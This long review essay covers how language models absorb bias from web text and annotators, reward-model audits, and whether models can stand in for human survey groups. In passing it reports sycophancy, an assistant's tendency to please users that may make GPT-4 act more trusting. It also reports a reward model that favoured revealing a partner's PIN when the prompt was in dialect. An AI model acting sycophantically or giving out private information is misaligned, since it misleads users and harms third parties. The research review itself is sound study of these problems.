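The example assumes that the reward model fits this pair exactly, whereas a real one has to fit thousands of pairs at once and will fit some of them poorly. It also assumes that tuning reaches its theoretical optimum and that A and B are the only answers. The Bradley–Terry model treats all annotators as sharing one set of preferences, so it gives the same gap whether 30 percent of people firmly prefer B or everyone slightly prefers A but sometimes chooses B. The figure of 4,800 to 1 therefore illustrates the mechanism and is not an estimate for any real assistant.

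Developers often want this sharpening. If A is the right answer to a sum and B is wrong, odds of 4,800 to 1 in favor of A are excellent. Sharpening becomes a problem when the question has no correct answer, as with many questions that social scientists ask models.

The same arithmetic can magnify a slight preference among annotators. If 53 percent of them prefer A, the assistant in the example would choose it about 77 percent of the time. Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk suggest that stressed annotators may come to prefer more comforting replies, which would produce this kind of preference, but they have not tested the idea. If they are right, hiring more annotators under the same conditions would not remove the preference.

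### Audits of reward models

Researchers can examine a reward model directly by giving it pairs of texts and seeing which it scores higher. In *Reward Model Perspectives*, Yang (2025) used this approach to study whose opinions reward models favour. Yang gave seven open models 493 questions from American opinion surveys, converted their scores for the possible answers into percentages, and compared the percentages with the answers of 60 groups of people.

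The models differed in how closely they matched people overall, but the ranking of groups from best to worst matched was similar across models (an average rank correlation of 0.67). The closest matches were with people from the American South who had less formal education. This is surprising because AI models are usually seen as educated and Western in outlook, but it may be partly an artefact. Reward scores have no natural scale, so a model whose scores barely differ will appear to spread its opinions evenly and therefore look close to any group whose members disagree a lot. Describing a person from a particular group in the prompt did little to bring the scores closer to that group's opinions. Most of the data dates from the third quarter of 2024, and newer reward models may behave differently.

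In *Rejected Dialects*, Mire, Aysola and colleagues (2025) tested 17 reward models for the older bias against African American English. They used software to translate pairs of answers, one known to be better than the other, into the dialect. The models picked the better answer about 4 percentage points less often on average, and the drop was significant for 12 of them. One model favoured a refusal when the prompt was "What is my partner's iPhone PIN?", but favoured a reply that gave a PIN when the "is" was missing, as is common in the dialect.

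All 17 models also gave lower scores to the translated answers than to the originals. But speakers had rated one translation tool's output as only moderately natural, so awkward writing may explain the lower scores. On human-written texts, mostly tweets, six models significantly favoured mainstream English and nine favoured African American English. The evidence for lower accuracy is therefore stronger than the evidence for a general bias against the dialect. Mire and colleagues think a shortage of the dialect in preference data may explain part of the drop. The problem would then be missing data, as with the gaps in web text.

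The broadest audit is by Ghazaryan and Dönmez (2026), in *Better Reward Models Are Not Always Less Biased*, who tested 27 models and analysed five leading ones in detail. One of their tests used StereoSet, which pairs a stereotyped sentence with one that contradicts the stereotype. For example, after a sentence introducing an Arab man, one continuation calls him a probable terrorist and the other a pacifist. The researchers report the log-odds, ln[p/(1 − p)], where p is the share of pairs in which the model prefers the sentence that contradicts the stereotype. Zero means no preference, and a negative number means that the model tends to prefer the stereotype. These are the results for Skywork-8B, which was once the top-ranked model of its size:

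| Stereotypes about | Pairs | Log-odds | Share preferring the anti-stereotype |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gender | 242 | −0.560 | 36% |
| Profession | 827 | −0.315 | 42% |
| Race | 976 | +0.289 | 57% |
| Religion | 78 | +0.416 | 60% |
| All four | 2,123 | −0.037 | 49% |

The model leans towards stereotypes about gender and jobs and away from those about race. These tendencies nearly cancel out, so the last row makes the model look almost perfectly neutral. The religion figure is based on only 78 pairs and could be due to chance. The other leading models mostly showed the same split. Of the 16 dedicated reward models in the wider group, 12 significantly preferred gender stereotypes and none preferred the opposite. On race, seven preferred the stereotypes and seven avoided them, and the models that avoided them ranked higher.

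One explanation is that annotators and developers have paid more attention to racism than to sexism. The audit can't confirm this, because it didn't vary the preference data. The link between a model's rank and its avoidance of racial stereotypes also disappeared when Ghazaryan and Dönmez compared models built on the same family of base models. *Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining* (2026) gives another reason to doubt that labels are the only cause. In its experiments, reward models trained on the same preference data but built on different base models still differed systematically in their values.

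The audit results also depend considerably on how researchers test for bias, so a good score on one gender test is weak evidence that a model is unbiased about gender. ArmoRM-8B had the strongest preference for gender stereotypes of the five leading models on StereoSet, but showed almost no preference between "he" and "she" on Winogender, a test that changes only the pronoun in a sentence. Skywork-8B strongly favoured male pronouns on Winogender, but adding an explicit instruction to complete the text cut its log-odds by more than half.

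### Keeping the disagreement, and what it costs

Defenders of majority voting can fairly reply that some disagreement is error. The annotators of *ToxiREX* (2026), a dataset of toxic comments in context, reviewed their disagreements and sorted them by cause. In some, an annotator had made a mistake. In others, both answers were correct, or the disagreement followed from an earlier one about the same comment. Only the rest looked like real differences in judgement. A method that preserves every label will also preserve the mistakes. Separating out the mistakes takes a second round of work, and the annotators often found it hard to decide on a cause.

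Another reply is that developers should define "toxic" precisely and train annotators to apply the definition. This should reduce disagreement, but whoever writes the definition then decides what counts as toxic. A precise definition also doesn't guarantee fair labels. Researchers found bias against African American English even in some datasets with detailed definitions, according to the 2021 study by Sap and colleagues.

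Developers can preserve disagreement between annotators by training a model on the proportions of labels. If two annotators choose "hate" and one chooses "offensive", the training target is 67 percent "hate" and 33 percent "offensive" instead of a single label. This requires no new labels, but proportions from three people are very rough and don't show who disagreed. Developers can also train a model to predict each annotator's labels separately, but this requires many labels from each person.

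Muhumuza and colleagues tried both methods on HateXplain. A standard classifier was right on 80 percent of the undisputed posts and 58 percent of the disputed ones. Training on proportions made almost no difference. Predicting annotators separately and averaging the results lowered accuracy on disputed posts to 55 percent. The researchers conclude that the remedy has to come earlier, when people write the labels. But accuracy assumes that a disputed post has a right answer, so it is an odd way to judge these methods. The second method did lower the classifier's confidence. When it was wrong about posts on the border between hateful and offensive, its average confidence was 0.50, compared with 0.71 for the standard classifier. A researcher could use these lower scores to decide which posts a person should read.

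Jury learning, which Gordon and colleagues propose, lets the user choose whose judgement counts. A model first learns to predict how each annotator in a dataset would label a new comment. The user then sets the make-up of a 12-person jury by characteristics such as gender, race and politics. The software draws matching annotators at random, predicts their labels and combines them. It does this for 100 juries and reports the median result.

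In a trial, the researchers asked 18 moderators of online communities to design juries and could analyse 16 of the designs. The juries had 2.9 times as many non-white members as the dataset's annotators, and they changed about 14 percent of the decisions on whether a comment was toxic. Most of the moderators wanted to give more weight to the groups that the comments targeted. The choice of jury therefore matters, though we can't tell from this figure whether the new decisions are better.

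The method needs demographic details about annotators, which many datasets, including HateXplain, don't have. Small groups may have too few annotators to fill their seats on the jury, especially when a user wants a combination such as Black and non-binary. The user also chooses the jury, and one who picks racist jurors will get a racist classifier. Choosing jurors by group can encourage the user to assume that one member speaks for the rest. Gordon and colleagues reduce this risk by modelling individuals and showing how much the members of each group differ.

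A simpler option is to give priority to labels from the people a post is about. Suvarna and colleagues trained classifiers on group members' labels, and the better one beat the best existing tool by 5.5 percent on their test. But this approach requires people from targeted groups to read a lot of abuse about themselves. Muhumuza and colleagues say such work should at least be voluntary and properly paid, with mental health support.

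*Understanding Annotator Safety Policy with Interpretability* proposes adding the rules of underrepresented groups to those of the majority. The paper's rules can only make a model judge more content unsafe, so adding them would help where the majority overlooks harm but could not help speakers of African American English, who complain that classifiers flag too much.

For preference training, *On the Algorithmic Bias of Aligning Large Language Models with RLHF* (2024) proposes changing the penalty so that the assistant gives each answer as often as annotators preferred it. In the earlier example, it would choose A 70 percent of the time and B 30 percent. Developers would have to restrict this to questions of opinion, since the assistant would otherwise give wrong answers to sums as often as annotators had preferred them, and they would have to judge which questions are matters of opinion.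 The assistant would also reproduce the annotators' preferences, and Mire and colleagues point out that for most preference datasets, outsiders know little about who the annotators were.

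## The view that models can stand in for human groups

Some social scientists see the bias that models pick up from web text and annotators as a resource rather than a fault. If a model has learned how conservatives and liberals talk about each other, a researcher who asks it to answer as a conservative might get much the same answers as real conservatives would give. A study of prejudice that used a model in place of people would even need the model to reproduce the prejudice.

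The evidence for this view is good in American party politics and in forecasting which survey experiments will work. It is much weaker for groups that are written about mostly by other people, and sensitive research is often about these groups.

### Many biases in one model

Argyle, Busby and colleagues (2022) gave the standard statement of this view in *Out of One, Many*. They argue that a model contains many biases, each tied to a kind of person, and that the prompt selects among them. They object that most discussions treat bias as a single property, as if GPT-3 were racist or sexist to some degree. When GPT-3 answered as a young, upper-class white man and strong Republican, it described Democrats as liberal, socialist, communist and atheist. When it answered as a middle-aged Hispanic man and strong Democrat, it described Republicans as ignorant, racist, misogynist and homophobic.

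Argyle and colleagues use the term "algorithmic fidelity" for how closely the relationships between ideas, attitudes and social backgrounds in a model match those in real groups. They propose four criteria:

1. Readers can't tell the model's answers from human ones.
2. Readers can infer from an answer what kind of person the prompt described.
3. The answer follows naturally from the prompt in form, tone and content.
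4. The answers show the same relationships between ideas, demographics and behaviour as human data.

The criteria have no numerical thresholds but call for repeated support across datasets, measures and groups. A caricature could meet most of them. If a model imitates conservatives in crude clichés, readers will find it especially easy to guess the speaker's politics. Only a comparison with human data would expose the caricature.

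### Correcting for who is online

Argyle and colleagues accept that internet users are unrepresentative. Their remedy, silicon sampling, relies on splitting an overall result into two parts:

P(V) = Σ P(V | B) · P(B)

Here V is a vote, B is a background, and the sum runs over all backgrounds. A model without further instructions takes the mix of backgrounds, P(B), from its training text. The researcher replaces that mix with backstories from a representative survey.

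Suppose half of a country's voters are urban and half rural, and that 70 percent of urban voters and 20 percent of rural voters support a certain party. The party's true support is 45 percent. If urban people write 80 percent of the web text, a model prompted without a backstory might estimate support at 60 percent. Prompting it with equal numbers of urban and rural backstories would correct the estimate to 45 percent.

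This works only if the model accurately estimates how each group votes. If its training data about rural voters came mostly from urban writers and it estimates rural support at 40 percent, the national estimate will be 55 percent, and matching the mix of backstories to the population will not correct it. The error is also easy to miss when the group is small. If rural voters were 2 percent of the population, the same 20-point error would change the national estimate by only 0.4 points.

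### What GPT-3 got right

In their first test, Argyle and colleagues used a survey in which Americans had listed four words to describe each party. They wrote a backstory for each respondent and had GPT-3 produce its own lists from it. Human judges then evaluated both sets of lists, though four words gave them little information. The judges thought that 61.7 percent of the human lists and 61.2 percent of GPT-3's were by humans. They guessed the writer's politics correctly for 60.1 percent of human lists and 52.8 percent of GPT-3's, compared with 33 percent by chance.

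The second test used voters from the American National Election Studies. Each backstory gave up to ten facts, including race, gender, age, ideology, party and church attendance. The researchers then compared the probabilities that GPT-3 gave to each candidate's name after "In 2016, I voted for", or the same words for 2012 or 2020. Its choices correlated with people's reported votes at 0.90 in 2012, 0.92 in 2016 and 0.94 in 2020. GPT-3's training text ended in 2019, so it could not have read about the 2020 result. The share of individual votes it matched varied more:

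| Respondents | 2012 | 2016 | 2020 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Everyone | 85% | 87% | 89% |
| Strong partisans | 97% | 97% | 97% |
| Weak partisans | 74% | 74% | 82% |
| Pure independents | 59% | 62% | 53% |

The backstory included the person's party, which is nearly enough to predict a strong partisan's vote. For independents in 2020, GPT-3's predictions were little better than chance. Argyle and colleagues reply that political scientists also find these voters especially hard to predict. That is fair, but the result suggests that much of GPT-3's success came from using party to predict the vote.

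The third test is more convincing on this point because it covered many attitudes. The researchers had GPT-3 predict a person's answer to each of twelve survey questions from that person's answers to the other eleven. They measured how strongly each pair of answers was associated, on a scale from 0 to 1. On average, the associations in GPT-3's data differed from the human ones by only 0.026, and mostly the same pairs were strongly or weakly associated in both. Argyle and colleagues concluded that researchers of American politics could use silicon samples to explore hypotheses before paying for a human study. They did not claim that GPT-3 could reproduce particular individuals.

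### Interviews instead of demographics

In *AI Simulations Grounded in Rich Self-Reports Increase Accuracy and Reduce Distortion*, Park, Zou and colleagues (2024) tried to reproduce individuals. They have since redone the work with Claude Opus 5.5, a 2026 model from Anthropic. An AI voice interviewer spoke with 1,052 American adults for about two hours each about their lives and opinions. The participants then answered the General Social Survey, a long-running American questionnaire, and repeated it two weeks later. The researchers gave Claude different information about each person and asked it to predict that person's answers, after removing the target questions from the prompt.

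| Basis for the prediction | Answers matched |
|---|---|
| Most common answer to each question | 59.3% |
| Demographics | 60.4% |
| Survey answers | 69.3% |
| Interview | 69.4% |
| Interview and survey answers | 72.8% |
| The person's own answers two weeks later | 79.5% |

This is the strongest evidence that a model can stand in for a person, but it also weakens the case for the older method of simulating people from their demographics. Those simulations did barely better than giving everyone the most common answer. They also distorted the sample as a whole, which matters because a defender of silicon sampling could say that it aims to match groups, not individuals. The simulated answers varied only 70 percent as much as real ones. Adding interviews and survey answers raised this to 87 percent.

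*LLM Social Simulations Are a Promising Research Method* (Anthis, Liu and colleagues, 2025) cites a well-known figure from the 2024 version of the study, in which simulations predicted people's answers 85 percent as well as people's own earlier answers did. On the same scale, the newer interview simulations in the table score 87 percent, but predicting the most common answer scores 75 percent.

The gain seems to come from facts about the person, not from how they talk. Accuracy fell only to 68.7 percent when the researchers replaced transcripts with bullet-point summaries, and to 67.1 percent when they randomly deleted 80 percent of each transcript. Interviews didn't help in economic games played for real money, where no prompt predicted people's choices better than the average choice did. Park and colleagues suggest that interviews may capture the values people express without showing how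 they act when money is at stake.

After the data collection and first analyses, three of the researchers co-founded Simile, which develops such simulations. Even so, they write that their findings do not establish that simulated observations can or should replace human ones.

### Predicting experiments

An experimenter often needs only the difference between two conditions, which a model may get right even when it gets many individuals wrong. In *Large language models can predict the results of social science experiments*, Ashokkumar, Hewitt and colleagues (2026) had GPT-4 simulate Americans' responses in each condition of 70 survey experiments, then compared the conditions. The experiments covered 469 effects and 119,330 real participants. GPT-4's predictions were about as accurate as pooled human forecasts. An earlier working paper by Hewitt, Ashokkumar and colleagues reported a correlation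 of 0.85 between the predicted and real effects.

GPT-4's accuracy stayed high for studies that appeared after its training data ended, so it wasn't simply recalling published results. This makes the result more persuasive than that of *Can Large Language Models Replace Human Subjects?* (2024), in which GPT-4 reproduced 76 percent of 618 main effects. Those experiments came from leading journals, so its training data may have included reports of them.

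Anthis and colleagues report how other forecasters did in the 2024 version, with correlations adjusted for measurement error. GPT-4 scored 0.91 and crowdworkers scored 0.84, so common sense probably accounts for much of GPT-4's accuracy. Two versions of GPT-3, the model family that imitated voters so well, were nearly useless here, at −0.09 and 0.25, so success on one task is a poor guide to success on another.

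GPT-4 was better at ranking effects than at judging their size. Bickley, an economist at Queensland University of Technology, notes that its estimates were about twice as large as the real effects. Combining GPT-4's estimates with human forecasts gave more accurate predictions than using either alone.

### Whether the obstacles can be overcome

Anthis and colleagues name five obstacles to simulating people with models and argue that researchers can overcome them. The first is a lack of diversity. In a game where players choose a number from 11 to 20 and earn a bonus for choosing exactly one less than their opponent, models almost always chose 19 or 20, while people's choices varied widely around a median of 17. The second is bias, by which they mean inaccuracy about particular groups. The third is sycophancy, the tendency to please the user, which may explain why GPT-4 acts more trusting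 than people in some experiments. The last two are alienness, where a model produces human-like results by non-human means, and poor generalisation to unfamiliar people and questions.

Their proposed remedies include richer prompts, fine-tuning on social science data, and asking the model to predict responses as an outside expert instead of playing the respondent. They also warn that making a model fairer can make it a worse simulator. For example, a model that avoids stereotypes by simulating equal numbers of male and female Fortune 500 executives would be wrong, because about 90 percent were men in 2024. A model that simulated most American pharmacists as men would also be wrong, because 60 percent are now women.

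Alienness and generalisation are harder to fix, and Anthis and colleagues rely partly on general progress in AI to solve them. Later results from Park and colleagues give some reason to doubt that better models will automatically simulate a more varied set of people. With demographic prompts, the older GPT-4o showed little loss of variety, while the much more capable Claude Opus 5.5 lost a good deal.

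### The practical case and its conditions

Even imperfect simulation is attractive because human studies are slow and expensive. Generating GPT-3's word lists cost Argyle and colleagues $29. Researchers can use a simulated sample to try out question wordings or decide which of twenty messages to test on people. Anthis and colleagues think models are already good enough for this kind of pilot, where missing an interesting possibility can be worse than a false alarm. They hope simulation could eventually also help students and researchers in poor countries who can't afford large samples.

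Estimating sample sizes, a popular use of simulations, can leave a study with too few participants. An article from Stanford (2025) about Anthis's work lists this among the things simulations can do. The number of participants needed to detect an effect is roughly proportional to one over the square of the effect's size, so researchers who relied on a forecast of twice the true effect would recruit a quarter of the people they needed. In five experiments, the best-informed simulations by Park and colleagues overestimated effects by a median factor of 4.9, which would mean recruiting about one twenty-fourth of the people needed.

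The ethical case concerns studies that could hurt participants. Grossmann, Feinberg and colleagues (2023), in *AI and the transformation of social science research*, suggest using models for research on violence, or to create predator and victim characters for studies of online sexual predators. They also mention situations that few people have experienced, such as long space travel. A simulated victim can't be traumatised by a question, but researchers would still need evidence from real victims to know whether the answers were right.

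Grossmann and colleagues attach conditions to using models in place of human participants. At a minimum, they would use simulations to generate hypotheses and then confirm these in people. They say researchers should vary the prompts systematically, check that the model's responses measure the intended concept, and work out whether a bias reflects the population or the way developers built the model. Researchers should also have access to base models, because developers fine-tune assistants to reflect the world as it should be.

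Bail (2024), in *Can Generative AI improve social science?*, is also hopeful about surveys and experiments, but warns that training-data bias can damage the research and that generative AI can spread low-quality studies. Bail wants social scientists to build open-source infrastructure so that they don't depend on companies for their research tools. A company can change or withdraw a model without notice, after which nobody can repeat the studies that used it.

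### Whose voice the text contains

The argument for silicon sampling depends on training text containing enough of each group's own writing for a prompt to recover that group's views. A backstory can only select among patterns the model has already learned. Argyle and colleagues tested this premise where it was most likely to hold, since Republicans and Democrats write a great deal about politics and pollsters constantly report their views. GPT-3 matched 94 to 97 percent of Black respondents' votes, but about nine in ten Black voters chose the Democrat in those elections, so answering "Democrat" every time would have been nearly as accurate.

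Prompts can recover some information about less familiar groups. *Answering the persona, not the person* (2026) cites a test on the European Social Survey in which adding a country label raised the median correlation between simulated and real country averages from −0.03 to 0.52. Even the higher correlation accounts for only about a quarter of the variation between countries. Countries are also documented by newspapers, parliaments and national surveys, so the result may not extend to groups with fewer written records.

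Refugees, transgender people and small ethnic minorities have written much less text. Filters may remove some of it, and most of the remaining text about them can come from outsiders. Writing the prompt in the first person doesn't solve this. Anthis and colleagues warn that naming a demographic may steer the model towards text about the group, such as a blog post on race, as well as text by its members. This possibility is central to the 2025 critique by Wang, Morgenstern and Dickerson, who argue that models misportray the groups they imitate.

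Scarce training data can't explain every failure. Black adults and Republicans are not missing from the web, but *Can AI Stand In for Human Survey-Takers?* (Smith, 2026) reports especially large errors for both groups in Pew Research Center's tests. Failures are also harder to find when a group is scarce, because researchers who can't recruit enough members for a survey can't recruit enough to check a simulation either.

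Researchers can put people's own words from interviews in the prompt instead of relying on the training text to represent them. But they still have to recruit people to interview. Park and colleagues paid each participant $60 for the interview and first round of surveys, and conducted everything in English. They wanted 10.6 percent of their sample to be people without a high school degree, but got 2.3 percent.

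## The view that models misrepresent the people they imitate

Wang, Morgenstern and Dickerson (2024) argue in *Large language models that replace human participants can harmfully misportray and flatten* that models misrepresent people in predictable ways when they answer from a label such as "a blind person". They also argue that using such answers in place of people's own, as researchers may be tempted to do when they can't recruit enough members of a group, can do harm even if the models improve. *Nature Machine Intelligence* published the paper in 2025.

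There is strong evidence that today's assistants vary their answers too little when they imitate people, although Wang and colleagues are probably wrong about the main cause. The evidence that models answer as outsiders would is weaker, and the most direct test used four models from 2023.

### Misportrayal, flattening and essentialising

Web text rarely identifies its author. When a page contains the words "a blind person", the writer may well be sighted. A model prompted with that label will therefore draw partly on what sighted people have written about blind people. Wang and colleagues call the result misportrayal, meaning that the model describes a group as outsiders imagine it.

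They argue that pretraining causes what they call flattening, because rewarding likely text pushes models towards the most common answer and erases differences within a group, such as those between Black women and White women.

They also object to the prompt itself, because telling a model to speak as a Black woman treats race and gender as the explanation for a person's answer. This is essentialising, which means reducing an identity to a fixed set of traits. The objection would still apply if the model were perfectly accurate.

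A model can have one of these faults without the others. It could give varied answers that all repeat sighted people's ideas about blindness, or it could always give the answer most typical of real blind people.

### The test with 3,200 people

Wang and colleagues chose 16 American identities, defined by race, gender, race and gender together, age, or disability. For each identity, 100 members answered as themselves and 100 outsiders answered as they imagined a member would, for a total of 3,200 participants. In July and August 2023, the researchers also collected 100 answers per identity from each of four models: GPT-3.5, GPT-4, Llama-2-Chat and Wizard Vicuna Uncensored.

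They asked nine free-response questions. One was about what it is like to have a particular identity in American society. Two were about the political topics on which the groups differed most, three involved labelling or rewording short texts, and three called for ideas, such as the possible harms of an imaginary app.

After deleting words that named the identity, the researchers tested whether each model's answers were closer to the members' or the outsiders'. Six measures of closeness and four models gave 24 comparisons for the question about life in America and 48 for the political questions. For non-binary people, the models' answers were significantly closer to the outsiders' in 16 of the 24 and 32 of the 48. For people with impaired vision, the counts were 18 and 27. For example, when GPT-4 answered a question about immigration as a person with impaired vision, it mentioned "not being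 able to fully see the images of crowds at the border". Blind people have opinions about immigration that have nothing to do with eyesight, but a sighted person imagining those opinions might well start with eyesight.

White people had the highest count on the first question, 23 of 24. Wang and colleagues suggest that White Americans seldom mention their own race because they see it as the norm, so other people write much of the text that does mention it. If so, the groups at risk of being misrepresented are those that outsiders discuss more than members do, marginalised or not. This explanation fits the results, but the researchers proposed it to explain them and did not measure who had written the text.

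The counts are also less reliable than they look. The six measures overlap, and a statistically significant difference may be small. Members and outsiders often didn't differ significantly from each other, so a model's answers being closer to one group sometimes means little. Some participants also seem to have used a chatbot. One of the researchers read eight sets of answers and judged that 6 of the 100 outsiders writing as non-binary people had used one, compared with 2 of the 100 non-binary participants. For women, the figures were 8 outsiders and no members. The researchers left these answers in. Two of the six measures compare each model answer with the single most similar human answer, so a few chatbot answers among the outsiders could make the model seem closer to outsiders. For men and Millennials, more of the suspect answers came from members, which would bias the test toward members.

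Misportrayal did not appear in the labelling and rewording tasks. Wang and colleagues conclude that simulation does less harm in such tasks and may be acceptable for datasets that would cost too much to label by hand. But members and outsiders differed least on these tasks, so there was little misportrayal to find. The toxicity task had only three phrases. Suvarna and colleagues used thousands of posts and found that members and outsiders disagreed on more than a quarter of them.

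The results on flattening are much clearer. All four models gave less varied answers than people did on every question, by nearly every measure. The researchers sorted answers into five categories, for instance from conservative to liberal, and 100 answers from GPT-3.5 or GPT-4 tended to fall into only three. When asked about being non-binary, models repeatedly mentioned the difficulty of having one's pronouns ignored. Non-binary participants gave more complicated answers, and one participant used both "he" and "they".

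### Why the variety disappears

Likelihood training rewards a model for matching the frequencies in its training text, so it does not by itself favour the most common answer. If 60 percent of a group's written answers to a question are A, 30 percent are B and 10 percent are C, the best prediction gives A, B and C those same probabilities.

Variety can disappear later, when software picks words from these probabilities. A setting called temperature, T, raises each probability to the power 1/T and rescales the results to add up to one. A temperature of 1 leaves the probabilities unchanged. At 0.5, the three answers would have probabilities of 78, 20 and 2 percent. Real models apply the setting to one token at a time, so whole answers don't follow this formula exactly. Wang and colleagues used a temperature of 1, so the setting can't explain their result either.

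The most likely cause is post-training, which all four of their models had been through. Even the "uncensored" one had been fine-tuned, on examples with the moralising removed. Grief-Albert, Bo and colleagues tested this in *Emulate or Estimate?* (2026) by comparing three base models with the assistants built from them. The models answered 59 economic questions from a Pew survey, as Americans in general and as members of six groups such as Democrats and Protestants. On a measure that counts near misses as smaller errors, the base models came closer to the real answers in all 21 comparisons. The word pairs in the assistants' answers overlapped 8 to 14 times as much as those in the base models' answers, although the researchers had raised the temperature to 1.5.

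Base models shrank the differences between groups to about 70 percent of their real size, while assistants roughly doubled them. Exaggerating the differences between groups while understating the variety within them is what one would expect from a stereotype. But on a stricter measure, the base models did better than an even spread across the options in only 11 of the 21 comparisons, so part of their variety is probably noise.

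Karouzos, Tan and Aletras (2026), in *Where does output diversity collapse in post-training?*, followed a small Olmo 3 model through each stage of post-training and measured how much 16 answers to the same prompt differed in meaning. Averaged over 15 tasks, the finished reasoning model kept 38 percent of the base model's variety and the general assistant kept 34 percent. Versions trained on rewards without first learning from example answers or preference pairs kept 93 percent. The reasoning model lost most of its variety while learning from example answers, all written by two other models. The general assistant's examples came from more sources, and it lost less variety at that stage but more in preference training. None of the tasks involved personas, and some of the loss was desirable because it consisted of wrong answers.

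Pretraining causes some of the loss of variety, because a model trained to match text preserves only the variety in that text. If few Black women write about a topic, even a model that fits the corpus perfectly will reproduce little of the variation in their views. But most of the loss seems to come from choices developers make after pretraining, which undercuts the claim by Wang and colleagues that flattening will persist for as long as models learn by likelihood from web text. Researchers can avoid much of this loss by using a base model, although the companies with the strongest models don't release theirs.

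Waiting for better assistants is less promising. *Annotations Mitigate Post-Training Mode Collapse* (2026) found that instruction-tuned models wrote much less varied stories than their base versions, and that the larger ones mostly did worse than the smaller ones. In *The Chameleon's Limit*, Xiao, Zhang and colleagues (2026) had eight assistants answer a 44-item personality questionnaire as 1,144 personas, each with 26 attributes. The answers of 2,058 real people spread fairly evenly over the range of possible personalities, while most of the models' answers clustered. One model chose the middle option 84 percent of the time. Adding more personas barely helped, and extra training on role-play narrowed the range further in the two cases they studied. The personas did not match the human sample, and the researchers had assigned each one high, neutral or low levels of the personality traits,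 which could itself produce clusters. But one model's answers also clustered when it used profiles of the real participants.

### Whether models answer as insiders or outsiders

Wang and colleagues limit their argument to models trained in the usual way on web text. If a model were trained on text linked to its writers' identities, the label "blind" could select what blind people wrote, and the argument for misportrayal would lose its premise. Flattening would remain if post-training causes it. The objection to essentialising would probably become stronger, because the training data would be sorted by identity. Building such a corpus would also mean recording the disability, race or gender of every writer in it, which many would have good reason to refuse.

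Defenders of simulation offer a more practical answer by replacing the label with a life story. *Identity, Cooperation and Framing Effects within Groups of Real and Simulated Humans* (2026) argues that base models respond well to context but need enough of it to capture one person's voice. Kang, Moon and colleagues (2025), in *Deep Binding of Language Model Virtual Personas*, tested this using the difference between insiders and outsiders. They had base models answer open-ended interview questions as imaginary Americans, used a second model to discard contradictory answers, and collected about 40,000 life stories. They then gave models the stories that matched real survey participants and asked what Democrats and Republicans are like.

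Real partisans rate their own party far more kindly than their opponents do, by about 1.6 points for each party on the scale used. Five base models reproduced between 3 and 42 percent of this gap when they had only a list of demographic facts, including party, and between 43 and 82 percent when they had the life stories. Longer and more consistent stories worked better.

So a label alone can miss how insiders see themselves, and more context recovers a good part of it. But the method may do less for groups that write less about themselves than partisans do, because a model also writes the life stories and could fill them with outsiders' clichés. More detail doesn't always help, either. In *How Well Do Large Language Models Capture Human Personality?* (2026), adding attributes to personas made them more alike, and the differences between them had a weak or even negative relationship to real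 disagreements between groups. The difference between a list of attributes and a life story may explain why this result conflicts with that of Kang and colleagues.

Research on disability deals with people closer to the groups Wang and colleagues were worried about. In *Shiny Stories, Hidden Struggles*, Bombieri, Ponzetto and Rospocher (2026) had three models from 2024 or earlier write social media posts as people with conditions such as blindness, autism and depression, then compared them with Reddit posts by disabled people. The models idealised disabled lives and left out much of the hardship. They also associated topics such as careers and entertainment more with personas whose prompts didn't mention disability. The idealised posts resemble a familiar outsider's story, in which disabled people exist to inspire everyone else. They could also reflect the cheerful tone that post-training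 gives assistants. The study didn't include posts by non-disabled people imitating disabled people, which would have helped separate the two explanations. Reddit users may also write more about hardship than other disabled people do.

A different task can produce the opposite result. Bombieri and colleagues cite a study in which models filled in questionnaires as disabled people and gave them less education, lower incomes and less satisfaction with life. Some of this reflects real disadvantage, so bleak answers are not necessarily prejudiced.

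A persona can also get the facts right and still misrepresent the people it imitates, so a designer who checks only the facts would miss the problem. Participants in *Understanding Down Syndrome Stereotypes in LLM-Based Personas* (2025) found that a persona with Down syndrome gave largely accurate information about interests and daily routines, but lacked individuality and spoke in an overly polished way. One participant thought some of its advice was right but unlikely to come from a person with Down syndrome.

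### Whether identity has to be in the prompt

Researchers sometimes add identities to a prompt only to get a wider range of ideas. Wang and colleagues tested whether demographic labels are necessary for this by comparing them with personality types, star signs, political leanings and short invented biographies. No model needed the demographic labels to reach its widest range. The biographies usually did best, partly because models repeated details from them, such as a pet's name. Star signs worked well for one model, which suggests that almost any variation in the prompt will widen the range.

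Demographic labels also led to caricature. On these questions, GPT-4 opened with "Hey girl!" when answering as a Black woman and "Hey buddy" when answering as a White man. This supports leaving the labels out when identity has no bearing on the question, but not when researchers want to know how groups differ. Surveys of real people record race and gender for that purpose.

Models don't always reduce a persona to its identity. When Xiao and colleagues asked their personas to judge 131 moral scenarios, political ideology explained at most 0.5 percent of the variation in any model's answers. The models seem to have ignored an attribute that ought to matter at least a little.

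### What changes to the prompt can fix

Wang and colleagues tried replacing labels with names, because people attach their names to what they write more often than they attach labels. They used two names for each of four groups, such as Darnell Pierre for a Black man. Except for Black men on Llama-2, names usually moved the answers for Black men and women closer to those of real members, though not all the way. Names helped less for White men and women. They can't help with the two groups that were misportrayed most consistently across questions, non-binary people and people with impaired vision, because no name indicates either identity.

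In *The Prompt Makes the Person(a)*, Lutz, Sen and colleagues (2025) compared nine kinds of prompt on five newer assistants, using personas from 15 combinations of race and gender. Self-descriptions by non-binary personas were the least varied and contained the most words that set them apart from the default group, followed by those of Middle Eastern and Hispanic personas. The models had Black personas talk of resilience and described Asian women as "petite". They sometimes switched out of English when playing Hispanic people, but hardly ever when playing anyone else.

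Using surnames with titles, such as "Ms. Hernandez", reduced these patterns, as did an interview format in which the persona has already answered a question about race or gender. The gains were smaller on opinion surveys. For the best model, the interview format cut the average distance between simulated and real answers from about 0.14 to 0.12 when the prompt stated the identity, but brought no visible gain when a name conveyed it. Names can also convey the wrong identity. One model described a Mr. Jeanbaptiste, whose surname is associated with Black Americans, as a history enthusiast from Paris.

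Raising a model's temperature does little to reduce flattening, because it makes the wording more random without adding new points of view. Wang and colleagues raised GPT-4's temperature from 1 to 1.4. Its answers contained as many unusual words and phrases as people's did only at 1.4, when it was writing gibberish, and they were still less varied by the other measures. In a small check on one question, reminding the models that being a Black woman is only one part of a person's identity also made little difference.

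### Speaking for other people

The ethical objection concerns who gets to speak, so better prompts don't answer it. Wang and colleagues point to a long history of outsiders speaking for disabled people. Parents and carers of autistic people have often campaigned for medical treatment, while many autistic people would prefer accommodation and less stigma. Designers have blindfolded sighted people instead of asking blind people, though someone newly blindfolded doesn't get around the way someone who has been blind for years does. Using simulated respondents could continue this practice at a much lower cost.

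People who take part in a study also have some power over it. Rossi and colleagues cite a 2024 paper by Agnew and colleagues, which notes that participants can refuse, drop out, or correct researchers who have misunderstood something. A persona does none of these things, which makes the study worse.

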